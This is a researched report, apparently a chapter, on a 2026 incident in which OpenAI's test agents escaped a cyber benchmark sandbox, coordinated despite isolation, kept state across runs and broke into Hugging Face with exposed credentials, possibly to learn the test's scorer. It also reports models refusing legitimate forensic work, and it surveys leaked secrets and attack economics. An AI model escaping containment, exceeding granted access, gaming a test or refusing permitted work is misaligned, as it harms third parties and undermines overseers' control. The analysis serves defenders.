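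The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work in order to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI had given them for installing code packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face.

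In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to agents running an internal research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, an outside team, think they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?*, Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the commands it saw, whereas the outside team analysed more than 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The second explanation is therefore better supported, although a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why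 it acted.

### Seventeen thousand actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a timeline of the attack from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The company recovered 17,613 actions, according to its companion animation, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The daily counts below add up to the same total and come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze.

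| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Leaving the test environment and setting up ways to send commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using collected credentials and reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

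On 11 July the agents averaged more than five actions a minute. A person who took one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days to match the total of 17,613 actions. That total is only about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents. This average is rough because the two counts come from different records, but it suggests that the pace came largely from the number of agents working at once and that no single agent had to be especially fast.

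Most of the agents' actions failed. Hugging Face says the agents tested many dead ends, changed channels when blocked, and returned to earlier leads, in a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company concludes that the actions together "produced enough coverage to find a viable chain" across several independent systems. "Coverage" here seems to mean the share of possible routes that the agents tried, whereas Brown and colleagues used the word for the share of problems solved.

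We can't calculate the chance of success per attempt from the total number of actions, because many were steps along the same route, some were repeats, and later ones built on the results of earlier ones.

The agents also kept their progress between runs, although each worked in a short-lived environment that should have erased it. They left tools, results and credentials on public websites and on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's own systems. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the site, and posted them on the board, where agents in later runs could use them.

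### From one server to several clusters

Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the server itself. A filter restricted which remote addresses a dataset could name but did not cover local files, so the server returned its own files, including credentials. A second flaw in the same part of the software then let agents run their own code on the server. Hugging Face calls this weakness unsafe dataset processing and lists it alongside exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

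The other three explain how the agents got from one server to much of the company. A rented cloud server can usually query a metadata service, which provides information about the server and can issue it temporary credentials. The programs that processed datasets could reach this service, so the agents could too. The agents used the server's identity to request more credentials. Hugging Face has since blocked these programs from reaching the service.

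According to noze, the agents had full control of one machine by 19:53 UTC. At 21:23 they enrolled it in the company's private network with a key they had found during the intrusion. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several clusters, groups of machines that a company manages together. The credential belonged to a shared connecting account, which a setup mistake had put in a group with unlimited rights. The equivalent at Marlow Maps was the deployment program that somebody made an administrator the night before a sale.

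The agents also found the secret key that Hugging Face used to sign its identity tokens. With it, they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them. The analyst agent in Irregular's simulated company used the wiki key in much the same way. On 12 July, another network key, meant for automated software builds, let them reach 181 devices.

OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on a single server to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a stolen key to open a draft change to Hugging Face's source code, which set off an automated build. The draft was then closed and never became part of a release.

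Some access limits worked. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system blocked its attempts to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets. Agents running the internal model got much further from a similar starting point. The server credential's permissions were narrow enough, but other credentials within reach had permissions that were too broad.

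### Other people's credentials

OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

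OpenAI didn't name the services, but the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud company, told the press that a Modal customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in (The Record, *OpenAI says rogue agent behind Hugging Face hack broke into additional services*). The agents took over this service and used it as their base. If it was the relay account in OpenAI's list, the agents needed no credential to enter it. OpenAI also said in its August report that the service required no login.

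OpenAI's models had used exposed credentials before the intrusion, while doing other work. On 13 May an agent in a training run needed a file of protein data for its task. It guessed that the file was on Hugging Face and searched there with a user's token that was already public. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that these events led to the July attack, but they show that its models had started trying exposed tokens when they were stuck, including on tasks unrelated to security.

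The agents in the July intrusion also left signing keys, and code for using them, in a part of OpenAI's systems that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the keys and code and made themselves new administrator credentials in a few steps. The first agents had needed a long search to get that far.

### Repetition, nonsense and dry runs

The attack was also clumsy. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* summarises a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with input from nearly 700 heads of corporate security. The agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, most likely because copies working in parallel lost track of what the others had done. They followed skilled steps with malformed or pointless commands and filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent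 text. They also left encryption keys behind, which later helped the investigators.

The Cloud Security Alliance considers the attack a failure because the agents obtained partial answers to a different test, CyberGym, instead of the ExploitGym solutions. That judgement assumes the agents were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and if so, the files they copied are a poor measure of success.

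The repetition hardly mattered to the outcome, because nobody shut the agents out at the first sign of trouble.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that every destructive request the agents made to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that the agents weren't trying to break anything. But a dry run can also reveal whether an account has permission to do something, so agents looking for an easy way to map what a stolen credential allows would make the same requests.

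### Alerts on a Saturday night

The agents gained administrator rights over the clusters late on a Saturday. Their last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, about 39 and a half hours later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the company's detection of signs of the attack to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. Accounts differ on what went wrong after that. In noze's reading of the timeline, nothing connected the separate alerts while the attack was under way. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* says the system connected them correctly but rated the result too low to wake anyone in time. Hugging Face's first notice fits Recorded Future's account better. So does one of the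 company's fixes, under which a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI had warnings too. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised against stopping the test, saying it wasn't necessary. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed cyber tests two days later. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

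Hugging Face thinks the number of actions changed the defender's problem, because the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. But each failure was also a chance to notice the intruder. If only one action in 100 had raised an alert, defenders would have had about 176 alerts. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, repeated attempts to assume credentials helped reveal the agents.

A large number of failed attempts makes it easier to see that something is wrong, but harder to work out which attempts succeeded and what the intruder has obtained. Seeing that something is wrong is enough for a defender who is willing to disconnect a suspicious server straight away. A defender who has to understand the attack before acting would have had little time in this case, because the agents went from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

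During the cleanup, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials because the agents had scrambled much of what they sent. Hugging Face recovered the rest by reconstructing the agents' encoding. Otherwise, an intruder might have been able to keep using them.

The investigators used AI for much of the reconstruction because they could not work through 17,600 actions by hand. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused a large part of the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

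### New flaws or old mistakes

Security specialists disagree about what let the agents in. OpenAI emphasised the previously unknown flaws its models discovered, and called the incident unprecedented. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues instead that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials, and that only the operator's speed and independence were new. noze likewise blames three ordinary mistakes for turning a break-in into a serious incident: the connecting account with unlimited rights, the signing key stored where a compromised program could read it, and the network key.

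The agents needed a new flaw to leave OpenAI's test environment, and they exploited flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software to get onto its servers. After that, they moved mostly by using valid credentials that had too many rights. Hugging Face thinks a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses.

Several of the later steps therefore required only searching until a key worked, but an agent could not have reached them without finding the first flaw.

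Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, goes further and argues that the attack succeeded because each failure cost so little. That is plausible, since the agents faced no penalty for failed attempts. OpenAI has said only that the models used a "substantial amount" of computing power to reach the internet. Each failure probably cost little, but running hundreds of agents for days on a leading model could be expensive, and a criminal group would have to pay for it.

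### What the logs leave out

The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the server they were using as a base while it was fighting off the intrusion. It then matched these with records from its own systems. The count omits anything the agents did elsewhere or that neither set of logs recorded.

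One outside team independently saw part of the evidence because its threat-intelligence service had automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 objects, of which the team retrieved 510. They included command output and tools from dozens of separately named families, so the team could reconstruct part of the operation command by command. But the files span just over eight and a half hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign, and they passed through only two of the agents' many channels. They support Hugging Face's account of the busiest evening but reveal little about the other four days.

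The companies' accounts have changed as they learned more. On 16 July Hugging Face described two ways of running code on its servers, but by 27 July it had established that one of them only read files. It later corrected its description of Modal to say that only a customer's service had been open. It also appears to have become less certain about what the agents took. In the text that skybrian-links reproduces, the five datasets the agents opened contained test solutions, but in the text that Schneier quotes, the names and files only "suggest a connection" to the tests.

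According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its source code, but OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft change before the branch disappeared. Both may be correct if Hugging Face meant changes that were still there when it looked. Even so, someone who read only the July account would misjudge how far the agents got.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the story came out. Its first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The later report shows that the alert on 19 July concerned a different set of agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that the link to Hugging Face emerged only during the investigation that followed. The first version is more flattering, though not exactly false. In the company's favour, the fuller report includes several facts that embarrass it, such as the advice in June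 to let the test continue. OpenAI also paid the security company CrowdStrike to help and let Wijk and colleagues read transcripts on its premises.

Security vendors have a different interest because they sell defenses. Recorded Future follows its analysis by describing its products for connecting weak signals, though it concedes that nobody can guarantee they would have stopped the attack. Its account of the failed alert is still useful because it matches what Hugging Face published, but its claims about what defenders need deserve less weight.

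### How investigators knew it was an AI agent

When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it was confident that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model the agent used. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed, or a downloadable model with no safeguards. It did not mention that the intrusion might have come from an AI developer's own test.

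The confidence that software carried out the intrusion came from the pattern of behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance lists signs such as repeated successes and streams of incoherent text. The agents also tried to solve their test on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, which, according to the review, no human would have done. Together these signs are persuasive, but most are faults that may become less common as models improve. That would make it harder for investigators to tell whether an agent, a script or a team of people carried out a fast, tidy intrusion.

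The evidence identifying OpenAI was much firmer. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

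That kind of match is rarely available, because a victim usually has only its own logs and criminals don't share their side of the intrusion. Most claims that an intruder used AI will therefore rest on speed and style, which are the weakest parts of the evidence here.

Publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. An agent that tries a company's logins and fails may appear in the logs only as background noise, and nobody writes a detailed report about it. Successful intrusions that go unnoticed are missing too. OpenAI disclosed the account-level break-ins from other tests only after the attack on Hugging Face made it review what its models had been doing. Published cases therefore show what agents can do, but not how often they succeed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have since disclosed similar incidents, but the number of tests that caused no trouble remains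 unknown.

### From a failed test to a hostile campaign

This attack was easier than a criminal's would be because OpenAI had removed safeguards that its customers' models have, supplied the computing power, and set a task that rewarded persistence. The company maintains that the protections on its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is its own assessment, and it is no reassurance about downloadable models. Recorded Future considers the incident a serious warning but accepts that it doesn't prove autonomous cybercrime is already happening on a large scale.

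Other conditions would favour the criminal. Nobody was steering the agents, and they spent much of their effort repeating finished work or tampering with a test. A person who checked in twice a day could have told them to stop repeating work and to keep their encryption keys out of the victim's reach. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that its observations may not hold once models improve or experienced people direct them.

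The agents also sought very little, although they had administrator rights over several clusters and access to the company's source code, private network and messaging system. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they opened was five datasets connected with security tests, and they left its public models and software packages alone. The damage was modest because of what the agents were looking for. An intruder with the same access who wanted to sell data or tamper with widely used software could have done much more damage.

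## Counts of exposed secrets and excess permissions

The agents at Hugging Face moved through the company's systems largely by using working keys they found along the way. An agent's chances of doing the same elsewhere depend on how common exposed secrets and excess permissions are, and how long they last. Most counts of secrets start with a program that looks for text resembling a key. These counts differ mainly in whether anyone then checks that the key works.

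### Secrets in public code

The largest regular count comes from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes to code) on GitHub during 2025, up 34% in a year. Public commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. But the total matters more to the secrets' owners than the rate, because an intruder can scan all the new code.

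*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's count a vendor measurement, not a census, because it depends on what the detectors cover, what they define as a secret and how they treat duplicates. For example, GitGuardian first published a figure of 23.8 million for 2024, but lowered it to about 21 million after improving its filter for false alarms and reprocessing its older data. The increase in 2025 would have been about 21% if measured against the original figure.

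Across 2025, commits written with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked secrets about twice as often as the average public commit. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, then fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without it.

### How many of the detected secrets work

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the landing pages of about 10 million popular websites for credentials to 14 services, such as cloud providers and payment companies. They found about 2 million pieces of text that looked like credentials and tested them with harmless requests to the providers. Of these, 1,748 worked, or fewer than one in 1,000.

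That ratio makes detectors look worse than they usually are. About 98% of the candidates matched a loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which also fits many tracking numbers and file fingerprints. Among candidates for services other than GitHub and Cloudflare, which has a similar problem, 1,609 of 7,518 worked, or about 21%. For services with distinctive formats, such as Stripe and OpenAI, most of the candidates that didn't work were genuine keys that somebody had already cancelled or replaced.

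GitGuardian also tested some of the secrets it found, and about one in ten worked. The share was 8.8% for secrets in configuration files that connect models to outside tools, and roughly 12% for secrets on company servers left open to the internet. If one in ten of the 28.65 million secrets in public commits also worked, that would be nearly 3 million. This is a rough guess, because the collections contain different kinds of secret.

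A test can also miss working credentials. An automated check has to send each credential to the service it belongs to, and many passwords and private keys don't identify that service. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million secrets that it cannot validate and rates 17,000 of them as critical.

A working key may still be of little use to an intruder. GitGuardian considers about 10% of valid secrets low-impact, for example because they open only a test system. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports 199 working credentials in software packages on the public site Docker Hub, but its checks usually could not determine who owned a credential or everything it could be used for.

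### Years of validity

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested keys that it had confirmed as valid in earlier years. GitGuardian found that 64% of those from 2022 still worked, as did 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. The company sometimes shortens the first figure to "64% of secrets leaked in 2022", which is misleading because the percentage excludes secrets that were already invalid or that it couldn't test.

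A year earlier, nearly 70% of the 2022 keys still worked. If the remaining keys stop working at the same rate, half of them will still work almost eight years from now.

GitGuardian says owners leave exposed keys active because they are afraid of breaking something. Leaving a key alone causes no visible trouble, but a company may have copied it into several repositories and build systems. If someone misses a copy when replacing the key, the programs that use that copy will stop working.

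The keys Demir and colleagues found had been on the websites for an average of 12 months. Two weeks after the researchers began emailing the owners to warn them, half of the exposed copies had gone, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, because many owners had deleted a key without cancelling it. After almost six months, the number of working keys was down by 44%, but the number of exposed copies had risen again from 706 to 1,019, probably because owners had accidentally republished some of them.

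ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes a more encouraging figure from the annual data breach study by Verizon, an American telecommunications company. The median time to deal with secrets found in a GitHub repository was 94 days. If that median covers only secrets that somebody eventually dealt with, it leaves out those that stay valid for years.

### Private repositories and developers' machines

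GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitors, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The company suggests that developers are less careful when they think outsiders can't see their code. However, a vendor generally sees private code only when a customer connects it, and companies that buy a secret scanner may have larger repositories or worse problems than most.

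The servers left open to the internet provide a partial check, because GitGuardian found them by scanning and not through its customers. Secrets turned up in 12% of the code repositories on them, about twice the public rate but well below 32.2%. This sample has its own bias, since all the owners had made at least one serious mistake with access.

Developers' machines also hold many secrets. In an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, malicious code packages collected credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of these machines, more than half of which were automated build systems rather than personal computers. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

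In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, so searching only the code would miss those leaks. A pattern-matching script can search messages in these tools too, but an agent can also read the conversation around a key to learn what it gives access to.

### Add-ons that leak

Some credentials now leak through agents' own skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions with code to teach an agent a particular job. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace.

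Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 suspect skills. The researchers ran each one in an isolated environment with fake credentials, three times under normal conditions and three times with hostile instructions hidden in material the skill had to read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the original sample. Carelessness caused the leaks in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious.

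Debug output was the most common fault, accounting for 73.5% of the faults in careless skills, or 59% of all 1,708 faults. A developer prints a key on the screen to check that a program has loaded it, then forgets to remove the print statement before publishing. This is worse than usual in a skill because the printed key goes into the model's prompt, and the model can repeat it.

Chen and colleagues also say that 89.6% of the leaked credentials are immediately exploitable. They actually measured how many skills leaked something while running, which was 466 of 520. The credentials in those runs were fake, so the result shows that a skill would expose its user's key, not that a working key is already there for anyone to take. The researchers describe these leaks as part of normal use, which is hard to reconcile with their own classification of 237 of the 520 skills as leaking mainly when they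 encountered hostile instructions.

Only 107 skills, about 0.6% of the sample, had a credential written into their files. The study does not describe any test of whether those credentials worked. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

### What the keys allow

Excess permissions are harder to count than exposed secrets. An auditor can compare what an account is allowed to do with what it has done recently, and count the rest as unused. Suppose the deployment program at Marlow Maps has 200 permissions and uses 20. The auditor would report that 90% are unused, but most of those might apply to services the company has never switched on. If one unused permission lets the program give itself more permissions, it matters more than the other 179. The percentage is therefore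 a poor measure of how many paths to privileged access exist.

Checking what a particular credential can reach is more informative. Demir and colleagues did this for the 119 working GitHub tokens they had found on websites. Together, the tokens gave write access to the code in 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and administrator rights over 7,942. The average of about 82 repositories per token is misleading because one token reached 3,496 and at least one reached none.

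The owner of an exposed token may not know how much access it gives. One such token belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that it took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts. It took a month to resolve half of the problems with missing or badly configured second login factors.

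### Credentials in real breaches

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Intruders first got in by abusing credentials in 13% of cases and by exploiting software flaws in 31%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the report's 19 years that credentials have not been the most common way in.

Part of the drop comes from a change in categories. According to Descope, which sells login software, Verizon now separately counts cases in which an intruder tricks someone with an invented story, and many of those also involve credentials. The share would have been 16% under the previous year's method. Credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method. The 39% is more relevant than the 13% for an agent that already has some access, because much of its search takes place after the first entry.

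The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites another Verizon finding, that 83% of privilege-escalation incidents did not involve exploiting a software flaw. The center, which publishes recommended security settings, points instead to misconfigurations, excess permissions and credential abuse. That explanation is plausible, but the 83% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

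These figures describe breaches that somebody discovered and shared with Verizon, and the data end in late 2025, so they provide little evidence of how agents gain access in 2026.

### Minutes to the first use

Researchers publish keys on purpose to find out how quickly somebody uses them. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test by his employer Entro, which sells protection for machine credentials. Entro posted working keys to Amazon's cloud service on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average, and the fastest came after nine. Cabra doesn't say how many keys Entro posted, so the average could rest on very few. His chart of times by site comes from a different company, Cybenari.

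Other tests gave different times. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that Cybenari's key on GitHub lasted 127 seconds and its key on PyPI, a site for Python packages, lasted 119 seconds. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that in a test by Clutch Security, keys on GitHub also lasted only minutes, but those on PyPI lasted several hours. A figure such as 17 minutes is therefore best taken as a sign that exposed keys are exploited soon, rather than as an exact time.

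The first person to try an exposed key may not be a criminal, because security firms and researchers also look for exposed keys. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center planted keys on GitHub, attempts to use them set off alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from a single company.

This speed doesn't require a language model. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac, 2024) lists similar experiments going back to 2020, before anyone had capable agents. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that GitHub lets anyone list new public repositories in real time. An ordinary script can watch that list and try every key that appears.

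Most of the attempts Entro recorded came from scripts of this kind. A few were labelled as coming from a web browser, and Cabra takes these to be people exploring by hand what a key gave access to. The label is weak evidence, because a script can send the same one. If he is right, though, people were still doing exploratory work that an agent could now do for them.

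## Security assumptions that priced in a human attacker

Many protections work mainly because exploring a company's systems by hand is dull and takes a skilled person's expensive time. An agent that can do this work cheaply weakens those protections without breaking any of them.

### Work factor and the break-even rule

Work factor, the effort needed to defeat a protection, comes from physical security. A safe is good enough if opening it costs a burglar more than the contents are worth. Computer scientists borrowed the idea in the 1970s, with reservations. They could calculate the effort of guessing a password. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords are too many for someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second gets through them in under half a second. But computer scientists couldn't calculate how long someone would need to find a mistake in the way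 a system's owners had built or configured it.

The forgotten dashboard at Marlow Maps is a mistake of that kind. Nobody could estimate what it would cost to search for it, so companies in effect assumed that few intruders would bother. AISI's exercise on its own platform provided one of the few real figures, with a five-step path costing less than £150 in tokens.

An attack pays when

p × V > C

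Here p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the search. A target is therefore worth attacking only if V is at least C / p. The table compares £150 of tokens with an assumed £5,000 for an expert's time, with the same chance of success for both.

| Chance of success | Target must be worth more than (agent, £150) | Target must be worth more than (expert, £5,000) |
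|---|---|---|
| 50% | £300 | £10,000 |
| 10% | £1,500 | £50,000 |
| 2% | £7,500 | £250,000 |

Suppose a thief could make £8,000 from the Marlow Maps customer database and has a 10% chance of reaching it. On average, an attack by a human expert would lose £4,200, so a sensible thief wouldn't try it, but an attack with an agent would gain £650.

How many more companies become worth attacking depends on how many lie between the two thresholds. If the number of targets halves whenever the required value doubles, a 33-fold drop in cost makes 33 times as many worth attacking. If the number is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the value, the increase is about sixfold. Even with a tenth of the expert's chance of success, the agent would break even on targets worth 30% of what the expert needs to break even.

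### Costs besides the search

The simple rule leaves out several things a criminal has to pay for. A fuller version is

p × (V − M) > C + K + q × L

M is the cost of turning access into money, K is the cost of setting up each attack and checking its results, q is the chance that an attack leads to an arrest, and L is what an arrest would cost the attacker.

Suppose M is £2,000, K is £100, and one attack in 1,000 leads to an arrest that costs the attacker £500,000, or £500 per attack on average. At a 10% chance of success, a target must now be worth at least £9,500 to justify an attack with an agent, and £58,000 to justify hiring an expert. The agent's search is still 33 times cheaper, but the threshold is only about six times lower. Marlow Maps, at £8,000, is no longer worth attacking, because even with free tokens the thief would make no profit.

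Once searching for a way in takes little effort, reducing that effort further has little effect, and the attacker's remaining work and risk determine which companies are in danger. Some of that work may shrink as well. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, describes a case Anthropic reported that August, in which a criminal used Claude to decide which data to steal and how much money to demand, and to write the extortion emails. The risk of arrest depends more on where the attacker lives, and hackers who work for a government may hardly face it.

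The rule describes people who attack for profit. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the one that deleted the PocketOS database had nothing to gain or lose, so a target's low value does not protect it from such agents.

### Hidden addresses and minor flaws

The developers at Marlow Maps never linked to their dashboard from a public page, so an outsider would have to guess that it exists. Hiding a page this way only makes it take longer to find. Security designers have advised since the 1970s that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, because its owner can guard and replace a key more easily than a secret design. In this case, that means requiring a proper login for the dashboard.

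Obscurity sometimes stops an agent, but not reliably. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested small language models on an imitation records service with a planted leak. In one session, one model found a working key but kept requesting the records from the wrong address until time ran out. In two other sessions, the same model used the right address and took the records in six requests.

Companies also leave minor flaws in place because combining them is tedious for a human attacker. Suppose a company knows of 20 flaws, and an attacker needs to use three of them in the right order. There are 6,840 possible sequences, but if the attacker can tell when each step has worked, they need at most 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 tries. A specialist who takes an hour per try would need up to 57 hours, which is more than a working week, while an agent that takes two minutes per try would finish in under two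 hours.

Rating flaws one at a time misses how they combine, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed their five-step path. The alternative is to rank flaws by what they lead to and start with those that many paths share. This method is well grounded in work on attack graphs, but it requires a fairly complete map of the system.

The UK's NCSC expects that organisations will have to do much of this postponed work at once. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said in May 2026 that sufficiently skilled people with AI could quickly exploit, on a large scale, "technical debt", meaning the repairs and updates that organisations have put off. He predicted a "forced correction", Computer Weekly reported. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*, he told organisations to prepare for a rush of software updates and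 to fix internet-facing equipment first, then cloud and office systems.

That order makes sense against outsiders, but it leaves internal flaws until last. An agent that starts from an employee's account, as AISI's did, encounters only internal flaws.

### A hundred guesses per account

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the US government's current rules for logins. Under the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, services must disable a password or other means of login after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. NIST chose that limit by weighing the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one.

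NIST also recommends that a service disregard earlier failed attempts once the account's owner logs in. An intruder who stops at 99 guesses and waits for the owner's next login could make 24,750 guesses over 250 working days. If a six-digit code were the only obstacle, that would give about a 2.4% chance of success per account. A script could do this without a language model. NIST allows lower limits, and it also requires services to reject common passwords and require at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

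Account lockout rules limit the number of guesses on one account, but not the number of other routes an intruder can try.

NIST does account for one kind of attack getting easier over time. Services must store passwords in a scrambled form that forces anyone who steals the file to do a lot of computation for each guess, and NIST wants them to increase that computation as computers get faster. No comparable adjustment is possible for misconfigurations, but a company can count denied requests across the whole system instead of at each login. AISI's more advanced alerting system caught its agents partly because they kept requesting identities they weren't entitled to.

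A login is more secure if it gives an attacker nothing to guess or copy. NIST calls a login phishing-resistant if it keeps the user's secrets from an impostor website without relying on the user's vigilance. One common type uses a security key, a small device that holds a secret and signs each login request together with the website's name, so a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one. One-time codes aren't phishing-resistant, because the user types them in and an impostor can pass them on to the real site.

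The same design also protects against a search through files, since a secret locked inside a device never appears in a log. Some security keys also require the user to press a button. NIST cites malware on the user's computer as a reason to require this step, and an agent running there can't press the button either. For convenience, NIST also permits cryptographic keys that users can copy between devices, but these give up some of this protection.

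Some services asked users to compare two codes and tap to approve a login. NIST no longer accepts this method because intruders sent so many requests that some people approved one to make them stop.

Phishing-resistant login protects only the login itself. Afterwards, the website gives the browser a temporary secret that keeps the user logged in, so an agent on a developer's machine may be able to use a session the developer has opened. Recovery codes are another way to get around phishing-resistant login. The keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other need separate protection.

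### Keys that outlast the search

Most of the keys that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Leaving them active was safe only if nobody came across them.

The faster intruders search, the less likely a key is to expire before they find it. Suppose an intruder takes 30 days on average to reach a particular key, with the same chance of success each day. A key that lasts for years will almost certainly still work when the intruder finds it, but one that expires after a day gives the intruder only about a 3% chance of finding it in time. If agents cut the average search to one day, the chance for a one-day key rises to 63%, and the key would have to expire within an hour to bring that down to about 4%.

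Short-lived credentials help most when a key leaks once, for example when someone pastes it into a chat. They help much less when the leak continues, for example when a program prints each day's new key in a log that an intruder can read. An agent that controls a server can also request new temporary credentials in the server's name, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

Drawing on the Hugging Face intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center recommends short-lived credentials, along with least privilege and monitoring of programs' accounts for the behaviour of "a very fast, very tireless human". The advice is sensible, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison of agents facing long-lived and short-lived keys.

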